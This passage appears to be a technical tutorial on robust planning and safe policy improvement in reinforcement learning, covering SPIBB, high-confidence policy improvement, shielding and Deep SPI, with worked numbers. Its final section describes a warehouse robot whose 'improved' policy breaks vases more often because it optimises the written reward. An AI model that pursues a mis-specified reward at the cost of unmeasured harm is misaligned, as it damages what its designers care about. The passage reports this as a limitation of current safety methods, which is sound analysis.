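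An s-rectangular set doesn't help with the corridors, because the link there is between different states. Grand-Clément also discusses several kinds of set that link states. One, called "lightning does not strike twice", limits how many states can depart from their estimates. If only two of the ten delivery steps can have the lower success rate, the worst-case chance of completing the delivery rises from 35% to 54%.

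### Comparing policies inside each model

A robust planner finds the policy with the best worst-case return, but a designer who already has a working controller, the baseline, usually wants to know whether a new policy would improve on it. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, showed that the usual test is too strict, since it accepts a new policy only if its return in its worst model is at least the baseline's return in the baseline's best model.

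Suppose there are two plausible models:

| Policy | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Smallest gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Candidate A | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Candidate B | 16 | 3 | −1 |
| Candidate C | 5 | 5 | −5 |

Candidate A is better than the baseline in both models, so the designer should accept it. It fails the usual test because its worst return, 5, is below the baseline's best, 10. The baseline would fail even against itself, since its worst return is 4. The test compares one policy's return in model 2 with the other's in model 1, although only one of the models can be true.

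Candidate B has the highest average return, but the designer should reject it because it loses 1 if model 2 is true. Comparing only the worst cases doesn't work either, because candidate C has a better worst case than the baseline but would lose 5 if model 1 is true.

Petrik and colleagues therefore compare the two policies inside each model. If ρ(π, ξ) is the return of policy π in model ξ, Ξ is the set of plausible models and $\pi_B$ is the baseline policy, they look for

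$$\pi_S \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{\xi \in \Xi}\big(\rho(\pi,\xi) - \rho(\pi_B,\xi)\big)$$

Copying the baseline gives a gain of 0 in every model, so the policy that maximizes the smallest gain has a smallest gain of at least 0. If the true model is in Ξ, this policy is therefore no worse than the baseline.

This matters most when the designer knows some parts of the world much better than others. In one example, the baseline makes a known mistake in one state and then takes the best action in a very uncertain one, where the return may be 10 or −10. Correcting the mistake adds 1 in either case. The usual test rejects the correction because the corrected policy's worst return, −9, is less than the baseline's best, 10. A test that compares the two policies within each model accepts it.

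The best policy may have to be random here too. In another example, the baseline earns 2 in one model and 1 in the other. One improved policy earns 3 and 1, and another earns 2 and 2. Each gains nothing in one of the models, but choosing between them with a coin toss earns 2.5 and 1.5 on average, a gain of 0.5 in both.

### A hard problem and a shortcut

Petrik and colleagues proved that finding this policy is NP-hard, even with a rectangular set. Even for a given policy, finding the model in which it gains least over the baseline is NP-hard. The problems are hard because the planner has to evaluate two policies in the same model. Suppose both policies use the same door, and the planner considers a model in which the door is less likely to open. Both returns may fall. Whether the gap between them narrows depends on how often each policy reaches the door, which depends on probabilities elsewhere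 in the model.

The problem becomes easy if the designer knows exactly what happens under the baseline. The baseline then has the same return in every plausible model, so the planner only has to maximize the new policy's worst-case return, which is ordinary robust planning.

Their approximation treats this as always true by setting the uncertainty to zero for every action the baseline would take and keeping it for all other actions. This is often reasonable, because the data usually come from running the baseline and errors in the baseline's transitions tend to affect both policies similarly. But the smaller set of models may leave out the true one, and then the guarantee no longer follows. For example, if the baseline's estimated return is 7 but its true return is 9, the approximation would lead to accepting a policy that is certain to earn 8.

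In an experiment on a simulated website, the states recorded a customer's progress and satisfaction, and the baseline ignored satisfaction. When data were scarce, the approximation improved on the baseline much more than the usual robust test did. It changed the baseline policy only where the model was accurate. A policy optimized for the estimated model, with no allowance for error, could be much worse than the baseline.

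In another test, the agent bought and sold electricity using a battery. The baseline distinguished only three price levels instead of ten. The approximation did best in most cases, though the results are averages over only five runs. The physics of the battery is well known, so the designer needed less data than usual and used records only to estimate price movements between the ten levels. Without the battery model, the designer would have had to estimate 1,000 combinations of state and action.

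### Building the set from data

Suppose the robot tries an action *N* times and succeeds in 75% of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the true success rate differs from the observed one by more than

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, 82 tries give a margin of 0.15, which produces the range of 0.6 to 0.9 in the earlier gamble. For the robust planner to prefer the gamble to a certain 7, the margin has to be below 0.05.

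A full model has many transitions, and the guarantee requires all their ranges to be right at once. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, divide δ equally among the transitions. For a model with 1,600 of them, this raises the number of tries needed for each action in each state:

| What the 95% confidence covers | Tries for a margin of 0.15 | Tries for a margin of 0.05 |
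|---|---|---|
| One transition | 82 | 738 |
| All 1,600 transitions | 246 | 2,214 |

Petrik and colleagues instead limit the total difference between the estimated and true probabilities, added over all possible next states. With |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, the limit is

$$e = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}$$

For 100 states, four actions and 95% confidence, *e* is 1.25 after 100 tries of every action in every state. Two sets of probabilities can differ by at most 2, so a bound of 1.25 excludes very little. After 10,000 tries each, or four million in total, *e* is 0.125. The formula requires so many tries partly because it allows for the robot getting from any state to any other. Galesloot and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the designer knows which transitions are possible.

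The shape of the set also matters. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that separate intervals can describe statistical uncertainty poorly and lead to very conservative policies. They and Iyengar prefer sets that limit the KL divergence between the estimated and true probabilities. With Iyengar's version, 82 tries and a success rate of 75% give a range of about 0.65 to 0.84 instead of 0.6 to 0.9. However, his formula is an approximation for large samples, whereas Hoeffding's inequality holds for any sample size.

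### When the true model is outside the set

The guarantee depends on the set containing the true model, which nobody can check directly. However, Grand-Clément notes that a robust policy is at least as likely to achieve its guaranteed worst-case return as the set is to contain the true model. The same reasoning applies to the gain over a baseline. The guarantee may also hold when the true model is outside the set, since the set can miss the true model in one state without lowering the return.

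This answers the objection only for errors that come from having too little data. The formulas assume that the state includes everything that affects the probabilities, and that the probabilities stay the same after the engineers collect the data. Suppose an action earns a reward of 10 when it succeeds, which happens 95% of the time on a dry floor and 45% on a wet one, but the state doesn't record whether the floor is wet. After 10,000 tries in a dry summer, the margin on the success probability is about 0.014, so the planner's lower bound on the action's value is about 9.36. In a wet autumn the action is worth 4.5. More summer data would narrow the range without correcting this error.

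A designer who expects such changes can widen the set, but then the robot will often reject good actions. The excess caution of rectangular sets is useful here, because they allow the probabilities to change from one visit to the next. They still don't protect against a change that takes a probability outside its range, or against a transition the designer wrongly believed impossible.

### Adding a list of unsafe states

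Since the guarantee covers only the written reward, Galesloot and colleagues combine policy improvement with a *shield*, which blocks dangerous actions. The designer marks some states as unsafe and others as targets. For each action, the planner computes the worst-case probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state before reaching a target, or never reach a target at all. The shield blocks the action if this probability is above a chosen limit, and an improvement method looks for a better policy that uses only the remaining actions.

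They tested shielded and unshielded versions of two improvement methods on four simulated tasks, with 1,000 runs per experiment. The largest task was a Pacman maze with two ghosts and about 118,000 states. In that maze, the average result of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs, for every amount of data. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, the shielded policies almost always stayed out of the holes, but when data were scarce they were so cautious that they didn't reach the goal. With plenty of data, the two versions generally performed about equally well.

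The baselines in these tests took random actions at least half the time, so the shield had a lot to correct. A carefully designed controller would probably benefit less. The method also compares the new policy with the shielded baseline, not the original one, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot will get as much reward as before.

The limit on risk applies to each state separately, so risks can add up as they did for the rover crossing sand. With the 20% limit used in three of the tasks, the shield would allow five actions in a row that each have nearly a 20% chance of disaster, for a total risk of about 67%.

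## Improving a policy from recorded data

Robust planning can guarantee that a new policy is no worse than the old one, but it often needs more data than engineers have. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) tried two robust methods on small problems, and the new policy failed the acceptance test every time.

Other methods of safe policy improvement can accept a change with less data. They start from the records of a working controller, and the engineers have to choose the new policy before trying it. This matters most when mistakes take a long time to show. Laroche and colleagues mention crop management and clinical tests, where a bad policy may stay in use for years before anyone can judge its results.

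### What the guarantee promises

Let ρ(π) be the average return of policy π in the real environment, $\pi_b$ the baseline policy and $\pi_{new}$ the policy that the method returns. Safe policy improvement requires

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi_{new}) \ge \rho(\pi_b) - \zeta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where ζ is the tolerated loss and δ the tolerated error rate. If the baseline earns 5.31 on average, ζ is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the new policy earns at least 5.21 with a probability of at least 95%. Since ρ is an average over many runs, the new policy may still do much worse on some of them.

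The guarantee is probabilistic because the records depend partly on chance, and another year of operation would have produced different ones. So δ limits how often the method returns a policy worse than the baseline, counted over all the records it might have received, but not the share of returned policies that are worse. Suppose engineers apply such a method in 1,000 warehouses. In 900 of them the candidate policy is worse than the baseline, and the method wrongly accepts 5% of these, or 45. In the other 100 the candidate is better, but the data are good enough for the method to accept only 30. The guarantee holds, yet 45 of the 75 accepted policies are worse than the baseline. A designer whose candidates are rarely better than the baseline therefore needs a smaller δ.

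### Testing a candidate on old runs

The most direct way to meet the guarantee is to test the new policy on the old controller's runs. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, do this with *importance weighting*, which counts each recorded run more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it. If a run τ earned R(τ), its weighted return is

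$$\hat\rho(\tau) = R(\tau)\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{new}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)}$$

Suppose the old controller turns left at a junction 80% of the time and right 20% of the time, while the new policy turns left 20% of the time and right 80% of the time. A left turn gives a reward of 1 and a right turn gives a reward of 2. Each recorded left turn has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each right turn has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If 100 runs contain 80 left turns and 20 right turns, the weighted average is (80 × 0.25 × 1 + 20 × 4 × 2)/100 = 1.8, which equals the new policy's true average reward.

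The calculation needs no model of the environment, because the transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out. It still works when the state omits something, such as whether the floor is wet, provided that both policies act on the same observations and wet floors stay as common as they were when the data was recorded.

The drawback is that the weights multiply over a run. If the old controller chooses between two actions at random at each of ten steps, and the new policy always takes the first, only one old run in 1,024 matches the new policy. That run has a weight of 1,024 and all the others have 0, so the estimate depends on very few runs. Laroche and colleagues cite a 2017 result that the data needed for such methods grow exponentially with the length of the task.

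To allow for bad luck, Thomas and colleagues accept a candidate only if a lower confidence bound on its return reaches a level the user chose, such as the old controller's average. Suppose the weighted returns average 1.2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the baseline earns 1.0. With a normal approximation, the 95% lower bound is the average minus 1.645 standard errors:

| Runs in the test | 95% lower bound | Result |
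|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 − 1.645 × 1.5/10 = 0.95 | Keep the old controller |
| 400 | 1.2 − 1.645 × 1.5/20 = 1.08 | Accept the new policy |

With 100 runs, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The candidate still looks better than the baseline, but the evidence is too weak. If the average and standard deviation stayed the same, about 153 runs would be enough.

The normal approximation can be wrong because a few runs with huge weights make the distribution very lopsided. Thomas and colleagues therefore offer three bounds. The first assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution but is very cautious. The second uses Student's t-test, which is close to the calculation above. The third uses the bootstrap, which recomputes the average on 2,000 random resamples of the data. In a simulation with similarly lopsided numbers and a permitted error rate of 5%, the cautious bound was never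 wrong in 100,000 trials at any sample size. The t-test was wrong less often than permitted when samples were small, and the bootstrap was wrong about 5% of the time at all sample sizes. Thomas and colleagues call their algorithm only "semi-safe" with the last two bounds because both rest on assumptions that are usually false.

The algorithm also has to avoid choosing and testing a policy on the same data. If engineers run 20 independent tests, each with a 5% error rate, on policies that are all slightly worse than the baseline, the chance that at least one policy passes is 64%. Thomas and colleagues instead use a fifth of the runs to choose one candidate and test it on the rest. With few runs, the search tends to find a policy that looks excellent in the training data and then fails the test. To prevent this, they limit the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one, and set the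 proportions by cross-validation.

Repeating the procedure as new data arrive increases the chance of accepting a bad policy. "High Confidence Policy Improvement" originally bounded this chance at 2δ over *k* rounds, which Thomas (2017) corrected to *k*δ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05, the chance could be as high as 50% over ten rounds, although Thomas adds that the true figure may be lower. A designer who wants to limit it to 5% over ten rounds can set δ to 0.005 in each.

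### Falling back on the baseline

A test of this kind accepts or rejects a policy as a whole. If a candidate is much better in the busy half of a warehouse but risky in the half with few records, the designer may have to reject it and lose the improvement. Laroche and colleagues avoid this with *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB), which decides separately for each action in each state whether to fall back on the baseline. "Bootstrapping" here refers to this fallback, not to resampling.

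The algorithm works as follows:

1. Count how often each action appears in each state in the records, and estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from the observed frequencies.
2. Mark every action whose count is below a threshold $N_\wedge$ as uncertain.
3. Estimate the value of each action under the current policy, starting with the baseline.
4. In each state, give every uncertain action the same probability as in the baseline, and give all the remaining probability to the best of the other actions.
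5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

Here is one state with a threshold of 20:

| Action | Baseline probability | Count | Estimated value | Greedy policy | SPIBB policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 200 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 150 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | 9.0 | 1 | 0.2 |

A greedy policy always chooses C on the basis of four samples. SPIBB keeps C's probability at 0.2 and moves A's probability to B, which gains 0.5 × (1.4 − 1.0) = 0.2 over the baseline whatever C is worth. If the four samples were lucky and C is really worth −5, the greedy policy earns −5, the baseline −0.08 and SPIBB 0.12. If C is really worth 9, SPIBB misses most of the benefit, but it still takes C a fifth of the time, so the next set of records will contain more evidence about it.

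The counts in this example don't match the baseline probabilities, as could happen if an earlier controller collected most of the data. The theory assumes that the baseline collected the data. In a test with randomly collected data, SPIBB still did better than its competitors, but it wasn't completely safe when the data contained 20 runs or fewer and the threshold was 10 or lower.

Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that can lower but not raise the probability of an uncertain action. If C had an estimated value of −3, the variant would stop taking it and give B a probability of 1. This variant has no proof of safety, but it was usually safer in the experiments, probably because a reasonable baseline tends to choose better-than-average actions, so the ones it rarely takes are often bad.

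### How SPIBB performed

The main experiment used a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent moves in the intended direction 75% of the time. The baseline had a return of 0.4 and the best possible policy had a return of 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets, used every method to train a policy on each one, and measured the average result and the average of the worst 1%.

Ordinary planning on the estimated model improved on the baseline on average but sometimes produced terrible policies, even with large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice even in these datasets, and the planner exploited the resulting errors in the model. The variant of SPIBB outperformed the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs, and the original SPIBB did slightly worse than the variant. High-confidence policy improvement was also nearly safe, but its policies were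 further from the best one. The robust planner often learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, instead of going to the goal.

One competing method penalized actions with few records. It did very well with a penalty weight of 0.003, but was too cautious at 0.004 and behaved like ordinary planning at 0.002. The λ in an impact penalty is hard to set for the same reason, because only a narrow range of values works well. SPIBB's threshold was easier to choose, since raising it made the method more cautious without making it useless.

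On randomly generated problems with 50 states, ordinary planning did best and was also safe when the baseline was poor, because almost any change was an improvement. SPIBB was too cautious in that case when the dataset was small. When the baseline was very good, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs.

Laroche and colleagues also combined SPIBB with a neural network to steer a simulated helicopter. Exact counts are useless because the helicopter is almost never in the same state twice, so they counted similar states, weighted by closeness. In 300 runs per setting, an ordinary deep learning agent did worse than the baseline on average and had the worst possible result in its bottom 10%. SPIBB improved the average with a threshold of at least 1, and the bottom 10% with a threshold of at least 8.

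### A guarantee too loose to use

The proof of SPIBB's safety says much less than these results. With |*S*| states, |*A*| actions and returns no larger than $V_{max}$, the tolerated loss is

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}} - G$$

where *G* is the new policy's gain over the baseline in the estimated model. For the 5 × 5 grid, with γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and a threshold of 20, the first term is about 128. No policy there can earn more than 1, so a guarantee against losing more than about 127 is empty. To bring the first term down to 0.1, the threshold would have to be about 33 million records for each action in each state.

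The evidence that SPIBB is safe at thresholds of 5 or 20 is therefore experimental. It is quite good for small simulated problems, but a designer with a different environment can't rely on the theorem instead. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) acknowledge in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* that researchers generally set the threshold by hand because the theoretical numbers are too large.

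### Getting more out of the same records

Two papers from 2019 relaxed SPIBB's requirements. With a hard threshold of 20 records, SPIBB treats an action with 19 records very differently from one with 20. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) replaced the threshold with a limit on policy change that tightens as uncertainty grows. They kept a proof of safety and reported better results than earlier methods.

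Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, studied records of human decisions, where the baseline's probabilities are unknown. They estimated the baseline from the data and lost little performance. In the example above, the estimated probabilities for the three actions would be 0.56, 0.42 and 0.01. These describe the behavior of whoever collected the data, not that of the current controller.

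Engelen and colleagues reduce the need for data by pooling records from states where an action has the same outcome probabilities. On a slippery floor, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square, so a slip on one square is evidence about the others. The designer needs to know which probabilities are equal, but not their values. Suppose action C has the same probabilities in six states, with four records in each. The pooled count of 24 is above the threshold, so the planner may now change how often it takes C.

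They also remove actions that can't be worth taking. If one action is worth at least 4 with the worst possible luck, and another is worth at most 3 with the best possible luck, the planner can discard the second without any data. A more exact version of this check was impractical because one solver took six hours to find that it couldn't remove any actions from a small grid, and another hadn't finished after twelve hours.

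In tests on five simulated environments, each repeated with 1,024 random seeds, removing actions and pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of up to about 100. Removing actions helped in only two of the environments, and pooling had no effect in a Pac-Man maze with no shared probabilities.

Pooling also spreads mistakes, so if the records contain too few slips, the planner underestimates the danger on every square. In three environments, the worst runs ended with a policy worse than the original, and pooling made these losses larger. In a game of rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed the problem and kept the saving in data. Engelen and colleagues point out that all the losses were within the permitted ζ, but ζ was about 2,895 in the Taxi environment, where a successful delivery earns 20 in the usual version.

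### Deferring when good policies disagree

SPIBB defers to the baseline where records are scarce, while the method in *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defers where several good policies disagree. The method handles single decisions between two options, such as whether to treat a patient. It uses part of the data to find the best-performing policy and others that do nearly as well, then lets each of the others abstain wherever it disagrees with the best one. It then uses further data to choose among the abstaining policies.

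Abstaining earns the average of the two outcomes plus a small bonus *p*. Suppose *p* is 0.05. If treatment gives an expected outcome of 0.52 and no treatment gives 0.50, abstaining is worth 0.51 + 0.05 = 0.56, so the policy abstains. If the outcomes are 0.80 and 0.50, abstaining is worth 0.70, so the policy recommends treatment. The bonus is used only in training. After deployment, the baseline decides every case in which the policy abstains.

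The combined policy must still pass a test on separate data, as in high-confidence policy improvement. Sawarni and colleagues try several bonuses in turn and return the first policy that passes, so they make each test stricter. With five bonuses and an overall error rate of 5%, each test has an error rate of 1%, and the bound is the average minus 2.33 standard errors instead of 1.645. In the earlier example with 400 runs, this lowers the bound from 1.08 to 1.03, which is still high enough to accept the policy.

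In more than 2,000 simulated trials, the method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. With 1,000 or more records, it found improvements more often than high-confidence policy improvement did, and the improvements were larger. A simpler method that never abstained did better with 500 or fewer records. All the data were synthetic, and the method doesn't yet cover tasks with a sequence of decisions, such as steering a robot.

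### Small steps while the agent keeps learning

All these methods use a fixed set of records to make one large change to the policy. An agent that keeps collecting data can instead make many small changes. Sham Kakade and John Langford proposed this in 2002 as *conservative policy iteration*. The agent estimates which actions would do better than its current ones and mixes a small share of that new behaviour into its policy. The share has to be small because the estimates describe the states that the current policy visits, and a large change would take the agent to other states.

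Their analysis was not meant for practical use. Thomas and colleagues found that in their gridworld, the method would need more runs to make a single change to the policy than they used in their whole experiment. Laroche and colleagues add that it requires restarting the environment from many different states, which is easy in a simulator but hard in a warehouse.

Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, use small steps with neural networks. In every state, the new policy must satisfy

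$$2 - C \le \frac{\pi_{new}(a|s)}{\pi_{old}(a|s)} \le C$$

for some *C* between 1 and 2. With *C* = 1.1, an action with a probability of 0.5 may move to anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55, and one with a probability of 0.001 may rise only to 0.0011. Bringing that rare action up to 0.5 takes at least 66 updates, and the agent collects new evidence about it along the way. Delgrange and colleagues prove that with finitely many states and exact estimates, the policy never gets worse and eventually becomes optimal.

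Their agent also learns a model of the world. In one example, the model predicts a reward of 20 in a region the agent has hardly visited, where the real rewards are negative. An agent that plans freely in the model goes straight there, while one that may change its policy by only 10% goes there slightly more often than before, receives the negative rewards and corrects the model. By the corresponding theorem, the real gain is at least the gain in the model minus an error ζ, which is proportional to the average length of an episode and to the model's mistakes on data from the current policy.

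The error also grows quickly with the size of the step. With γ = 0.9, the theorem multiplies the model's mistakes by 20 if the policy doesn't change, by about 29 if the largest ratio is 1.05, and by 120 if it is 1.1. The theorem doesn't cover ratios above 1/γ, which is about 1.11 here. For γ = 0.99, a common choice, the limit is about 1.01, so each update could change a probability by only about 1%. PPO, the standard training method that Deep SPI builds on, usually allows changes of 10% or 20%, and it removes the incentive for larger changes without preventing them. The practical algorithm therefore follows the theorem's general idea more closely than its conditions.

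Deep SPI seems to improve on PPO. In a small maze, chance sends the agent into one of two similar corridors. Moving up at the end brings a bonus in the common corridor and a huge loss in the rare one. PPO's network did not distinguish the two ends, so the agent gave up the bonus and earned about 4.8. Deep SPI learned to tell them apart and earned about 8. Across 57 Atari games with added randomness, it also scored higher overall than both PPO and PPO with an ordinary world model. A version of Deep SPI that trained its policy only on experience simulated by its world model did worse than both.

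This limit compares each policy with the one just before it, whereas a KL penalty usually compares the agent with a fixed trusted policy. A hundred updates that each lose no more than ζ could together lose 100ζ. The agent can also end up very far from its original policy, which is the purpose of the method but is a problem if that policy had good qualities that the reward doesn't measure.

### A broken vase that counts as an improvement

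Suppose a warehouse robot's old controller takes the detour around the vase 95% of the time and goes straight through it 5% of the time. The straight route is worth 6.56 in the written reward and the detour 5.31, so the controller averages 5.37. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB does the following:

| Recorded runs | Runs through the vase | New policy breaks the vase | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
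| 200 | 10 | 5% of the time | 5.37 |
| 1,000 | 50 | Always | 6.56 |

With 200 recorded runs, the return from the straight route is uncertain, so SPIBB copies the controller. With 1,000 runs, there is enough data to conclude with high confidence that breaking the vase earns more. The new policy breaks twenty times as many vases as the controller, but it satisfies the guarantee because its return is higher.

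High-confidence policy improvement reaches the same result with more data. For a policy that always goes straight, each recorded straight run has a weight of 20, so the weighted returns have a standard deviation of about 28.6. The 95% lower bound is 5.07 with 1,000 test runs, so the algorithm keeps the old controller, but it rises to 5.82 with 4,000 runs, and the algorithm accepts the new one. Deep SPI with *C* = 1.1 could raise the share of straight runs from 5% to more than half in 25 updates, each of which would count as an improvement.

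In all three cases, the vase is safe only because evidence is lacking. If the old controller never goes straight, the records contain no data on that route and SPIBB will never take it. But if the controller occasionally breaks a vase, SPIBB can learn to break vases from those records, and more data make this more likely, which is the opposite of what people usually expect from a safety method.

Galesloot and colleagues make the same criticism of SPIBB, because its guarantee only compares the new policy with a baseline that the designer assumes is safe. Their shield, which blocks actions whose worst-case risk is above a limit, therefore changes the baseline as well as the new policy. In the state with actions A, B and C, the four records of C leave its risk very uncertain, so the shield would probably block C if any of its possible results were unsafe. If it does, it splits C's probability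 of 0.2 equally between A and B, giving a baseline of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and SPIBB then moves all the probability to B. In their 2026 experiments, the shielded methods generally needed less data than the unshielded ones to reach a given level of performance.

More data can weaken this protection too. As the estimates become more precise, the worst-case risks fall and the shield permits more actions. In some tests, the shielded baseline became worse as the dataset grew, because Galesloot and colleagues kept the same risk limit. A stricter limit would have suited the large datasets but blocked too many actions in the small ones.

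Even a well-chosen limit can't protect a vase unless the log includes when vases broke. A controller's log may contain only the robot's position, actions and reward. An engineer who thinks of the vase a year later could add a penalty to the reward and rerun the policy improvement, but couldn't tell from such a log which of the old runs broke a vase.
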